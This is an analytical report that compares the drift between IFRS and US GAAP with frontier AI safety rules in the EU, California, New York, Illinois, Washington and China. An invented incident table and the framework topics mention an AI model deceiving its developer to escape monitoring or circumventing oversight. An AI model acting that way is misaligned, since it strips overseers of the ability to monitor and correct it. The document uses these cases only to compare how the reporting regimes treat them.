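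The boards have not moved together even on fair value. In 2018 the FASB changed what American companies must disclose about fair values in their notes, dropping some items that IFRS still requires and adding others. The rules for measuring fair value stayed almost entirely the same, but this is only weak evidence of lock-in, because neither board has shown much interest in a different definition.

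Goodwill is a better test, because one board seriously considered leaving the shared rule. When a company buys another for $300 million and the identifiable assets minus debts are worth $200 million, it records the extra $100 million as goodwill. Under both systems, a listed company keeps goodwill at that amount unless the goodwill loses value. The FASB spent several years considering a return to writing goodwill off in yearly instalments, which in this example would reduce profit by $10 million a year over ten years. It dropped the project in June 2022, and the IASB decided to keep its own rule later that year.

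The wish to keep the rules aligned may have influenced both decisions. But the FASB could also have stopped because the change did not seem worth its cost to American companies, regardless of what the IASB did. The episode is consistent with the weak form of the prediction but does not prove it.

The common revenue model and the common lease liability have also survived, though the FASB has changed some details around revenue. On this record, a board adds disclosures to a shared rule fairly readily and sometimes makes an exception, but neither board has replaced one of the main shared models. Additions cost companies less than replacements, so a board can justify an addition with only a modest preference for something different.

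### IFRS 18 and the American rule on expenses

The two systems have diverged more over new subjects than through changes to old ones. IFRS 18, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, changes the layout of the income statement. In 2006 the boards listed financial statement presentation among their joint projects, but the IASB finished this standard alone and the FASB has no equivalent.

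Companies using IFRS have had no common definition of operating profit. Take a company with revenue of $1,000 million, operating costs of $850 million, a $20 million share of the profit of an associated company, and interest costs of $30 million. Some companies would include the $20 million in operating profit and report $170 million, while others would leave it out and report $150 million. IFRS 18 settles the matter by sorting income and costs into operating, investing and financing categories:

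| $ million | IFRS 18 |
|---|---|
| Operating profit | 150 |
| Share of associated company's profit (investing) | 20 |
| Profit before financing and income taxes | 170 |
| Interest (financing) | −30 |
| Profit before tax | 140 |

The final figure does not change, but investors gain a subtotal that means the same thing at every company using IFRS, although not at American companies.

IFRS 18 also covers some of the adjusted figures that managers publish. If this company spent $15 million closing a factory, it might advertise an "adjusted operating profit" of $165 million. The company will have to explain that number in the notes to its accounts, where the auditor must check it. An American company can publish the same number outside its audited accounts, under separate SEC rules. The CFA Institute thought this could become a significant difference between the two systems.

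In November 2024 the FASB issued its own rule on breaking down expenses, which most listed companies will first apply to their annual accounts for 2027. An American company that reports $600 million as "cost of sales" will have to show in a note how much of that was inventory purchases, employee pay, depreciation and a few other items. IFRS 18 requires a similar note from companies that group their costs in this way, but the list of items is different. Investors in both places wanted more detail about costs, and the two boards wrote separate rules that take effect at almost the same time. In earlier years they would probably have tried to write a single rule.

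Separate work can also bring the systems closer. BDO's *IFRS Foundation Trustees advance strategic priorities* reports that by June 2026 the IASB had issued IFRS 20, which covers regulatory assets and liabilities, such as an electricity company's right to recover storm costs through later prices. American regulators had complained about the lack of such a standard when the SEC was considering IFRS, but it came 14 years after the SEC's staff published their final report.

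### Are the two systems moving apart?

The available studies seem to disagree. One finds no change in how comparable the accounts are, while another finds fewer differences than before. The CFA Institute warned that differences would "accelerate" in annual reports for 2024.

#### What the accounts show

Conaway (2022), in *Has Global Financial Reporting Comparability Improved?*, tested whether similar economic events led to similar figures in different companies' accounts, rather than comparing the wording of the rules. George Mason University's *The de-globalization of financial reporting* describes the sample as more than 20,000 companies in the 36 largest economies, grouped by the rules they used, over two periods, 1990 to 2001 and 2002 to 2018.

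In a common version of this method, the researcher uses a company's share return as a rough measure of what happened to it in a year, and estimates how its reported profit responds:

*profit* = *a* + *b* × *return*

Suppose profit is a percentage of the company's market value, and that *a* is 4 and *b* is 0.1 for company A, while *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.3 for company B. The researcher then puts the same returns into both formulas:

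| Share return | A's formula | B's formula | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| −20% | 2 | −3 | 5 |

The average gap is 3. Using the same returns for both companies removes the effect of one having had a better year, so a smaller average gap means more comparable accounting. Most of the gap here comes from B's profit falling much further than A's on bad news.

Conaway found that comparability rose between 2002 and 2018, but mainly among companies using local rules. Their accounts became more like those of IFRS companies, but not more like those of US GAAP companies. Comparability did not change among companies already using either IFRS or US GAAP. In an earlier doctoral thesis with the same title, covering 2000 to 2014, Conaway (2017) also found larger increases among companies using local rules, smaller companies, and companies in countries with weaker regulation.

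George Mason University attributes the levelling off mainly to the stalled effort to reach a single standard. That can't be the whole explanation, because the period from 2002 also includes the busiest years of joint work. Two other explanations are possible. Managers use a lot of judgement in applying any standard, so closer wording may not produce closer numbers. And companies did not have to apply the two largest joint standards, on revenue and leases, until 2018 and 2019, so the study could hardly have captured their effects.

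*Relative Effects of IFRS Adoption and IFRS Convergence on Financial Statement Comparability*, a commentary on a related study by Lin, Riccardi and Wang, argues that the study's measure probably captures comparability poorly. Share prices move for many reasons that accounts are not meant to record, which is a good reason to treat small changes in such measures with caution.

#### Who uses IFRS, and how long the list of differences is

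In July 2011, while the SEC was still deciding on IFRS, Insurance Journal (2011) reported Hans Hoogervorst as saying that the momentum behind the standards "can only be delayed but it cannot be stopped anymore". A year later, after the SEC's staff declined to recommend IFRS, some experts feared that undecided countries would lose interest.

*The Road Not Taken* (2025), by John Jiang, David Koo and Isabel Wang, studies the consequences of the failed convergence. According to George Mason University's summary of the results, *Does the world need a 'universal language' of accounting?*, the share of companies outside North America using IFRS rose from 53.3% in 2011 to 76.7% in 2022. Hoogervorst was right about the momentum of IFRS, but the United States has not followed.

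The American decision may still have had an effect despite the increase. Some countries had committed to IFRS while American adoption still looked likely. Taiwan, for example, announced its move in 2009 and required IFRS from 2013. More companies might also have switched if the United States had joined. But the figures do show that IFRS didn't unravel without American adoption, which had been the fear.

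Jiang, Koo and Wang also examined the lists of differences between IFRS and US GAAP that KPMG and PwC publish, and found that the number of differences peaked before 2012. Koo thinks the two boards learn from each other, and calls the result "managed divergence". On this view, two good sets of standards may work better than one, because a single worldwide standard would attract more political conflict and leave countries less freedom. The argument is reasonable, but a count of differences can't establish it. The count is also crude, because a minor exemption and a completely different model for loan losses can each count as one entry.

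#### How the findings fit together

| What was measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of profit figures among IFRS and US GAAP users | 2002–2018 | No change |
| Share of companies outside North America using IFRS | 2011–2022 | Up from 53.3% to 76.7% |
| Differences listed by accounting firms | Before and after 2012 | Peaked before 2012 |
| New standards issued by one board alone | From 2024 | Growing |

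The number of companies using IFRS does not show how much IFRS differs from US GAAP. The other results describe different years. The CFA Institute places the high point of convergence in the late 2010s, which is consistent with a list of differences that was longest before 2012 and then shrank. New standards could have lengthened the list again since 2024 without returning it to its earlier peak.

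The new segment rule, IFRS 18 and the American expense rule change what a company discloses or where it puts a figure, but not its final profit. Their effects would show up in a comparison of segment costs or operating profit, but not in a study of final profit. IFRS and US GAAP therefore appear to be growing apart in presentation and disclosure, but there is no good evidence that final profit figures are becoming less comparable.

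### How China, India and Japan moved towards IFRS

Each of Asia's three largest economies moved towards IFRS, and each kept control of the last step.

**China** converged with IFRS without adopting it. In 2006 its Ministry of Finance issued Chinese standards that followed most of IFRS, and listed companies began using them in 2007. The ministry decides when and how to reflect each later IASB change. It also kept some rules of its own. If a company writes a factory down from $100 million to $60 million and the factory later recovers its value, IFRS generally requires the company to reverse the write-down, but Chinese standards forbid it. The ban makes it harder for managers to take a large loss in one year and release it as profit in another.

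**India** also wrote its own version of IFRS. It published the standards in 2015 and phased them in from April 2016, starting with the largest companies. They depart from the IASB's text in several places. Banks were due to follow, but in 2019 the central bank postponed their move indefinitely.

**Japan** left the choice to companies. Since 2010 it has allowed those that meet certain conditions to use IFRS in their group accounts, and it later loosened the conditions. More than 200 have switched, including many of the largest. Japanese rules remain available, and some companies with American listings have used US GAAP. In 2015 Japan added a modified version of IFRS that, among other changes, required companies to write off goodwill in instalments. Almost no companies used it, probably because those willing to pay to switch wanted accounts that foreign investors would accept as full IFRS.

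These arrangements help explain Conaway's result for companies using local rules. Conaway told George Mason University that such companies apply those rules in a way that makes their accounts more comparable with IFRS accounts. IFRS therefore influenced accounting even in countries that never required it in full.

*International Accounting Convergence and Divergence* proposes four influences on how far a country moves toward IFRS: how widely other countries use it, how well it fits the country's existing accounting, how much the country depends on foreign finance, and how closely its regulator is connected with regulators abroad. Large economies often have ample domestic finance and established rules of their own, which makes the American outcome look less exceptional. The United States stopped further from IFRS than the other three, but none of those three simply replaced its own rules with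 the IASB's text for all listed companies.

### The SEC's warning of September 2025

On 10 September 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, told a meeting in Paris that the SEC might have to review its 2007 decision to accept IFRS accounts from foreign companies without reconciliation to US GAAP if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding". The decision, which Atkins had voted for as a commissioner, had seemed settled for almost two decades. Cooley's *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support* reproduces his argument. The SEC had dropped reconciliation partly because it expected the IASB to have stable funding. In 2021 the IFRS Foundation created a second board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes standards for reporting on climate and similar risks, and the foundation's trustees then had to find money for both.

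Bloomberg Law reported that the foundation replied that it funded the boards separately and that neither board's standards imposed requirements on the other. The foundation was also halfway through a two-year programme to cut costs and find long-term funding.

*"America First" Accounting Standards?* (Davies, 2025) put the IASB's 2024 deficit at about 2% of income and its reserves at close to £50 million, or two-thirds of a year's spending, though the figures appear to cover the whole IFRS Foundation. Reserves of that size make an early collapse unlikely. Howard Davies, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England who had served on a working group that recommended creating the ISSB, described the speech as "a warning shot rather than a near-term threat".

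Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026) reports that the foundation had a pre-tax surplus of £1.7 million in 2025, after a loss of £1.6 million in 2024. The improvement came from cutting costs, since income fell from £68 million to £66 million. These totals cover both boards, so they can't show whether the sustainability board was taking money from the accounting board.

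The larger problem is that most users don't pay. The IFRS Foundation (2025) said in November that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions requiring IFRS contributed to the IASB. Bloomberg Tax's *EU Urged to Boost Funding for Global Accounting Standard-Setter* (2026) reports that the foundation's chair of trustees, Erkki Liikanen, told the European Parliament in March that EU funding had not kept pace with inflation. A country can use the standards without contributing, so each has a reason to let others pay.

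In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) approved a five-year funding plan. The foundation will ask every adopting jurisdiction to contribute, seek money from participants in capital markets and try to earn more from licences. The IASB and the ISSB will each shrink to an expected ten members from 2028. The IASB may draw on its reserves until the new income arrives, while the ISSB has secured funding that the foundation expects to last through 2031.

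This is hardly the order of priorities Atkins asked for. Spending reserves gives the IASB a few years to find regular income, but it is not stable funding. Much of the work will fall to new leaders, including Sam Woods, a former head of British bank supervision, who began a five-year term as IASB chair after Barckow's term ended in June 2026.

### The review of foreign issuers

The SEC was already reconsidering its treatment of foreign companies for another reason. In June 2025 it published a concept release, which asks for comments before any formal proposal, on who should count as a foreign private issuer (SEC, 2025). The SEC gives these issuers special treatment on the assumption that they answer to a serious regulator at home and trade mainly on a foreign market.

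Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime* explains why the SEC doubted both assumptions. In 2003, the companies filing the annual report for foreign issuers most often came from Canada and the United Kingdom. By 2023, they were most often incorporated in the Cayman Islands and most often headquartered in mainland China. The shares of most foreign issuers now trade almost entirely in the United States.

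The SEC asked about several possible tests. A company might need to have a minimum portion of the trading in its shares take place abroad, be listed on a major foreign exchange, or come from a country whose regulation the SEC considers robust. A company that failed the test would have to follow the rules for American companies, including US GAAP.

This would affect different companies from those Atkins had in mind in Paris. A European carmaker with its main listing in Frankfurt would probably pass a test based on foreign trading, but it would have to produce a reconciliation again if the SEC reversed the 2007 rule. A Chinese internet company with shares only in New York might fail the test. Some of the largest Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, already use US GAAP, so their main burden would be complying with the other rules for domestic companies.

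Atkins said the release did not mean the SEC wanted to discourage foreign listings, according to Linklaters' *SEC Could Reconsider Whether Non-U.S. IFRS Issuers Must Reconcile to U.S. GAAP*. But the two issues soon merged. In March 2026 SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda called the use of IFRS without reconciliation "a major question being considered" in *Remarks At The Institute Of International Bankers 2026 Annual Washington Conference* (Uyeda, 2026). He said the agency had received more than 80 letters, some of which discussed requiring US GAAP from all foreign issuers. Uyeda shared Atkins's concern about the IASB's funding and added that foreign companies should not have a regulatory advantage over American ones.

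In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown describes a shift from deference to home-country rules towards "domestication", in which foreign issuers follow American reporting norms. It expects the shift to continue. So far the SEC has mostly held off on changing the rules for foreign issuers. In May 2026 it proposed to let American companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and to relax other requirements for most of them, but it largely left foreign issuers out until it finishes its review. A later client alert from Troutman Pepper Locke confirmed that the SEC had not yet proposed formal changes for foreign issuers.

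The SEC does not appear to have proposed any by December 2026 either. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), published on 23 November, A&O Shearman expected final rules on some of the domestic proposals in early 2027, and doubted that all of the agency's reforms would outlast the current administration. The 2007 rule is still in force, but foreign companies can no longer treat it as permanent.

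Restoring reconciliation would probably cost more than keeping it would have. Many companies have had no reason since 2007 to maintain staff or systems for US GAAP, and some of the newer differences take a lot of work to calculate. A European bank would need to estimate lifetime losses on all its healthy loans, which IFRS does not require. Davies warned that some companies might leave American exchanges instead.

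### Who pays for two systems

Having two accounting systems costs a listed American company with no foreign business almost nothing, and the company has avoided the cost of switching to IFRS. Since 2007, foreign companies listed in New York have also avoided most of the cost of having two systems. Costs are higher for an American multinational whose foreign subsidiaries must file local accounts under IFRS, because it needs a second set of figures for those subsidiaries.

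Investors bear much of the remaining cost. Anyone comparing an American company with a European one must adjust for differences in how the two systems treat leases, development costs and other items, or accept a rougher comparison. Large funds can pay analysts to do this. Conaway worries more about American retail investors, many of whom don't know how the two sets of rules differ. The 2022 study provides some evidence that comparability matters. The gap between the buying and selling prices of shares fell more for companies whose accounts became more comparable than for those whose accounts became less comparable. Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of the total cost of having two systems.

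Investors still ask for a single standard. In the CFA Institute's latest survey on the subject, 91% of responding members wanted all companies worldwide to use one. The cost to investors of having two standards is spread across millions of portfolios, while a listed company would see the cost of conversion in its own budget. This helps explain why investors' support for a single standard has had so little influence in Washington.

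Recognition can't have removed all the pressure to unify, because the SEC issued its timetable for adopting IFRS the year after it ended reconciliation, the G20 then called for a single standard, and the boards finished their largest joint standards between 2014 and 2016. But recognition satisfied the foreign companies and governments that had the most specific complaint against the United States. It also reduced the consequences of delay. When the SEC left its decision unresolved after 2012, no foreign company lost access to American investors, and no American company had to do anything.

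If the SEC withdrew recognition, the complaint would return, but convergence would not necessarily restart. In the years before 2007, the SEC offered to end reconciliation in return for progress on common standards. In 2025, Atkins made the continued exemption from reconciliation depend on the IASB's funding and priorities, and did not ask for further convergence.

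## Frontier AI rules from 2023 to 2026: what is shared and what differs

The FASB and the IASB had to reconcile two rulebooks that had developed separately. Frontier AI laws were more alike from the start, because lawmakers based them on the developers' own safety frameworks. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that takes this approach, and by July 2026 the governors of three American states had signed laws that do the same.

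### From company policies to law

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a policy that called for stronger safeguards if its models showed signs of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The three documents had much the same structure, and their safeguards included tighter security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

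In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no one could enforce these promises.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it left most of the method open. The Code of Practice supplied a method. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the Act, while others must show this in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

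California's governor signed *SB 53* in September 2025. The legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law therefore made an existing practice mandatory.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would replace much of the text, and the replacement closely follows California's law. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, through the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

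### The four regimes compared

In the table, "operations" are the calculations a developer's computers perform to train a model, a rough measure of its size.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Incident reports January 2027, frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Who must write a framework | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | As California | As California |
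| What it must contain | Risk tiers, tests, safeguards and rules for accepting risk | Ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use | Close to California | The same ten topics |
| What the public sees | A summary, where this helps to assess or reduce risk | The framework, with redactions, and a report on each new model | The framework | As California, plus a redacted audit report |
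| What only the regulator sees | Unredacted framework and risk reports | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports | As California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 days for the worst disruption, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for other harms | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
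| Outside checks | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | Developer describes its use of outsiders | No compulsory audit | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who enforces | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

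As of December 2026, only the EU and California have framework duties in force. The other two states have passed laws, but developers do not have to follow them yet.

### What the American states copied

The California and Illinois laws share much of their wording. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Both list the same ten framework topics in the same order and almost the same words, ending with "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modelled substantially on the other two.

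According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom's signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework. Copying the law saves a legislature much of the drafting work and spares developers a second set of definitions.

The copying was selective, though. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Illinois also requires developers to publish some risk summaries in a machine-readable format, file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. Its largest addition is the audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

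The engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, sets out how the audit works:

1. Each year from 2028, a large developer hires an outside auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor sees everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site or ban note-taking.
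3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which summarises the final bill, lists the same main duties. The bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards, but AI safety has nothing comparable. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint by an advocacy group for stronger federal rules, concludes that there is not yet a healthy market for independent verification of developers. The first audits may therefore vary considerably between auditors.

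Lawyers disagree about whether to stress the shared text or the additions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork". The first description fits the framework itself better, because a developer could write one document for all three states. The developer would also need to meet the shortest deadline for incidents and, from 2028, have an auditor.

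Illinois can also let a developer comply with federal rules on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits instead of its own, if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. In accounting terms, this is recognition. It extends only to federal rules, so compliance in California or the EU would not count.

Utah also tried to follow California, but its bill failed. HB 286 would have applied its heaviest duties to developers above the same two thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, requiring them to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

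### A similar document under European law

The EU and California both drew on the developers' frameworks rather than copying each other's wording, so they ask for much the same kind of document. But their rules apply to different companies, and EU regulators can do more with the document than California's can.

#### Who falls inside

The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) notes that the European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and a start-up with revenue of $50 million trains one with 2 × 10²⁶. The EU rules apply in full to both. California's law doesn't apply to the first company. It treats the start-up as a "frontier developer" but not a "large" one, so the start-up must publish basic facts about the model and report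 incidents but doesn't have to write a framework.

#### What counts as good enough

A Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics. The developer must follow the framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. But the ten topics set no minimum level of safety, so a company could comply by openly describing a weak safeguard and using it. ARI argues that none of the state laws guarantees an adequate framework. It wants binding federal standards, so it has an interest in finding the state laws insufficient, but the statutory text supports its argument.

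The EU rules set more substantive requirements. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the Code measure by measure. A signatory must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable by its own stated criteria. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model while it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must also give the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. Because the Act itself requires providers to reduce systemic risks, the Commission can object that a framework is too weak even if the developer has followed it fully.

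The Code also covers the harmful manipulation of human behaviour, which is missing from California's definition. It requires developers to define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached and to estimate when their own models will reach it.

California relies more than the EU on readers outside government. Its developers must publish the framework itself. They may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, but they must explain each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. The EU generally expects developers to publish only a summary, so a journalist can learn less from the European version, although a regulator can learn more from it.

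#### Which incidents they must report

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite a comparison by Gomez and others of the incident rules in California and the EU. It found that the two differ even in the kinds of harm they cover. Applying the definitions to three invented cases shows how far apart they can be:

| Event | California | EU Code |
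|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which raises the risk of catastrophe, but no one is hurt | Report within 15 days | No direct counterpart |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and no one is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| A model causes serious and irreversible disruption to a power grid, with $200 million of damage and no injuries | Probably no report | Report within 2 days |

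California counts stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, and the damage to the grid is below its $1 billion threshold. Illinois uses the same definitions, so its law would not cover either event, despite its faster deadline. A developer that built its reporting system for the rules on one side of the Atlantic would miss incidents that must be reported on the other.

#### What a breach costs

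The EU could fine a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million. Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, lists the Illinois maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the bill tracker BillTrack50 lists California's as $1 million. A state could add together penalties for several violations, but it would need 600 at $1 million each to match the EU's limit. For a company of that size, the state laws probably work mainly through publicity and the risk of being caught in a false statement.

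#### Whether one model can meet both

Schwab and colleagues set out the argument that a developer might sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. If so, strict European rules may change little elsewhere. They also cite the opposing view that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so customising a model for each market would cost too much. Both views are partly right, because a company cannot easily test or secure a model for European users alone, but it can easily send a fuller report to Brussels than it publishes in California.

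### Europe's enforcement powers

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. It can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

These powers could make the regimes diverge even if their texts stayed the same. If the Commission told a developer that its test for biological risk was too weak, the developer would have to improve the test or defend it. California's attorney general could not easily object to the same test if the developer had described it honestly. Each Commission decision would add detail specific to Europe, though the European and Californian documents would still look alike.

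It is uncertain how firmly the Commission will enforce the Act. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht, a critic of the EU's approach, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and points to repeated delays in carrying out the Act. However, the most important European delay of 2026 applied to the rules on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and did not change the date for general-purpose models.

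### What Washington might do

The federal government could override the state laws, set a minimum for them, or create an institution of its own. By December 2026 it had tried to discourage state rules but had not passed a law on frontier AI.

#### Pressure without a statute

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried other means, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state laws. Zhang and colleagues think that overriding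 state AI laws generally requires an act of Congress.

The administration may still be able to influence states through pressure where it lacks legal power, but it has had more success against individual bills than in stopping the template from spreading. Utah's bill failed after the White House letter. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 law, which concerned discrimination by automated systems rather than frontier models, with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. But New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the executive order, and Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months later.

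#### From a ceiling to a floor

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June 2026 House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year preemption. The two representatives then joined others in introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. These requirements follow the template, but unlike the present arrangement, the bill would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

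In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns the bill's ceiling into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. If Congress then set a seven-day limit for reporting incidents, developers in California would have to meet it instead of the state's 15 days, while Illinois could keep its 72 hours and any other state could also set a stricter limit.

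*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Trahan has not published the full text. The bill's prospects are uncertain even with a Democratic Congress, because 56 senators are fewer than the 60 usually needed to end debate and the 67 needed to overturn a veto. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, which is hard to reconcile with a floor.

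Industry groups argue that the states' rules conflict. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers AI laws of every kind, of which it counted 131 passed in 2025, so it shows little about three frontier laws that share most of their text. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a December debate in which the association's president complained of conflicting rules on age verification, a real problem but separate from frontier AI rules. At the same event, the sponsor of Utah's failed bill said he would reintroduce it in the coming session.

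#### A standards body and a voluntary accord

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed another approach in July 2026. Under his plan, developers would submit new models up to 30 days before release to an American standards body, which would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. The body would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

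The Hassabis plan would depart further from the template than either version of the FRONTIER Act. The template has a developer test its own models and explain how, whereas under the plan someone else would do the testing, and a developer could eventually need to go through the process before it could sell anything. Nguyen and colleagues list questions the plan leaves open, including who pays, whether developers must grant access, and what happens when a test result is itself a military secret. They compare industry funding to the way bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. They also expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and suggest reserving seats for allies.

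The administration has so far preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that it has no legal force. A company could use the same auditor for the accord and for Illinois's requirements, but the accord is a return to voluntary commitments like those made in Seoul.

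### China's different route

China regulates frontier models mainly through approval before release. Under rules from August 2023, the provider of a public chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion must register it and pass a security assessment. The assessment covers matters such as discrimination, reliability and whether the model upholds "core socialist values". A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk, mostly concerning content, individual rights and commercial fairness. A developer in China needs a regulator's consent to release a model, while one in California can release it after publishing the required documents.

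Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe an emerging global convergence on frontier safety frameworks, and they have some evidence from China. Official guidance lists biological weapons and loss of control among AI's risks. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have published a model framework with "yellow lines" that call for more safeguards and "red lines" that can stop a release.

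But the official guidance is not binding, and the commitments and the model framework are voluntary. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make frameworks compulsory, so it had not yet done so when they wrote. China shares much of the template's vocabulary and some of its company practice, but not its legal duty. It could add that duty while keeping its approval system.

### What smaller jurisdictions do

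Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty such jurisdictions, which they call middle powers. They included the EU because they judged that no company there had trained a model above California's threshold. They read laws, guidance, strategies and drafts as of 30 July 2026 and recorded each provision on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, or reporting serious incidents.

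| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions on at least three of the four subjects | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with at least one provision on all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision on each | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions in binding law | 22% |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU with a binding duty on developers to evaluate models | None |

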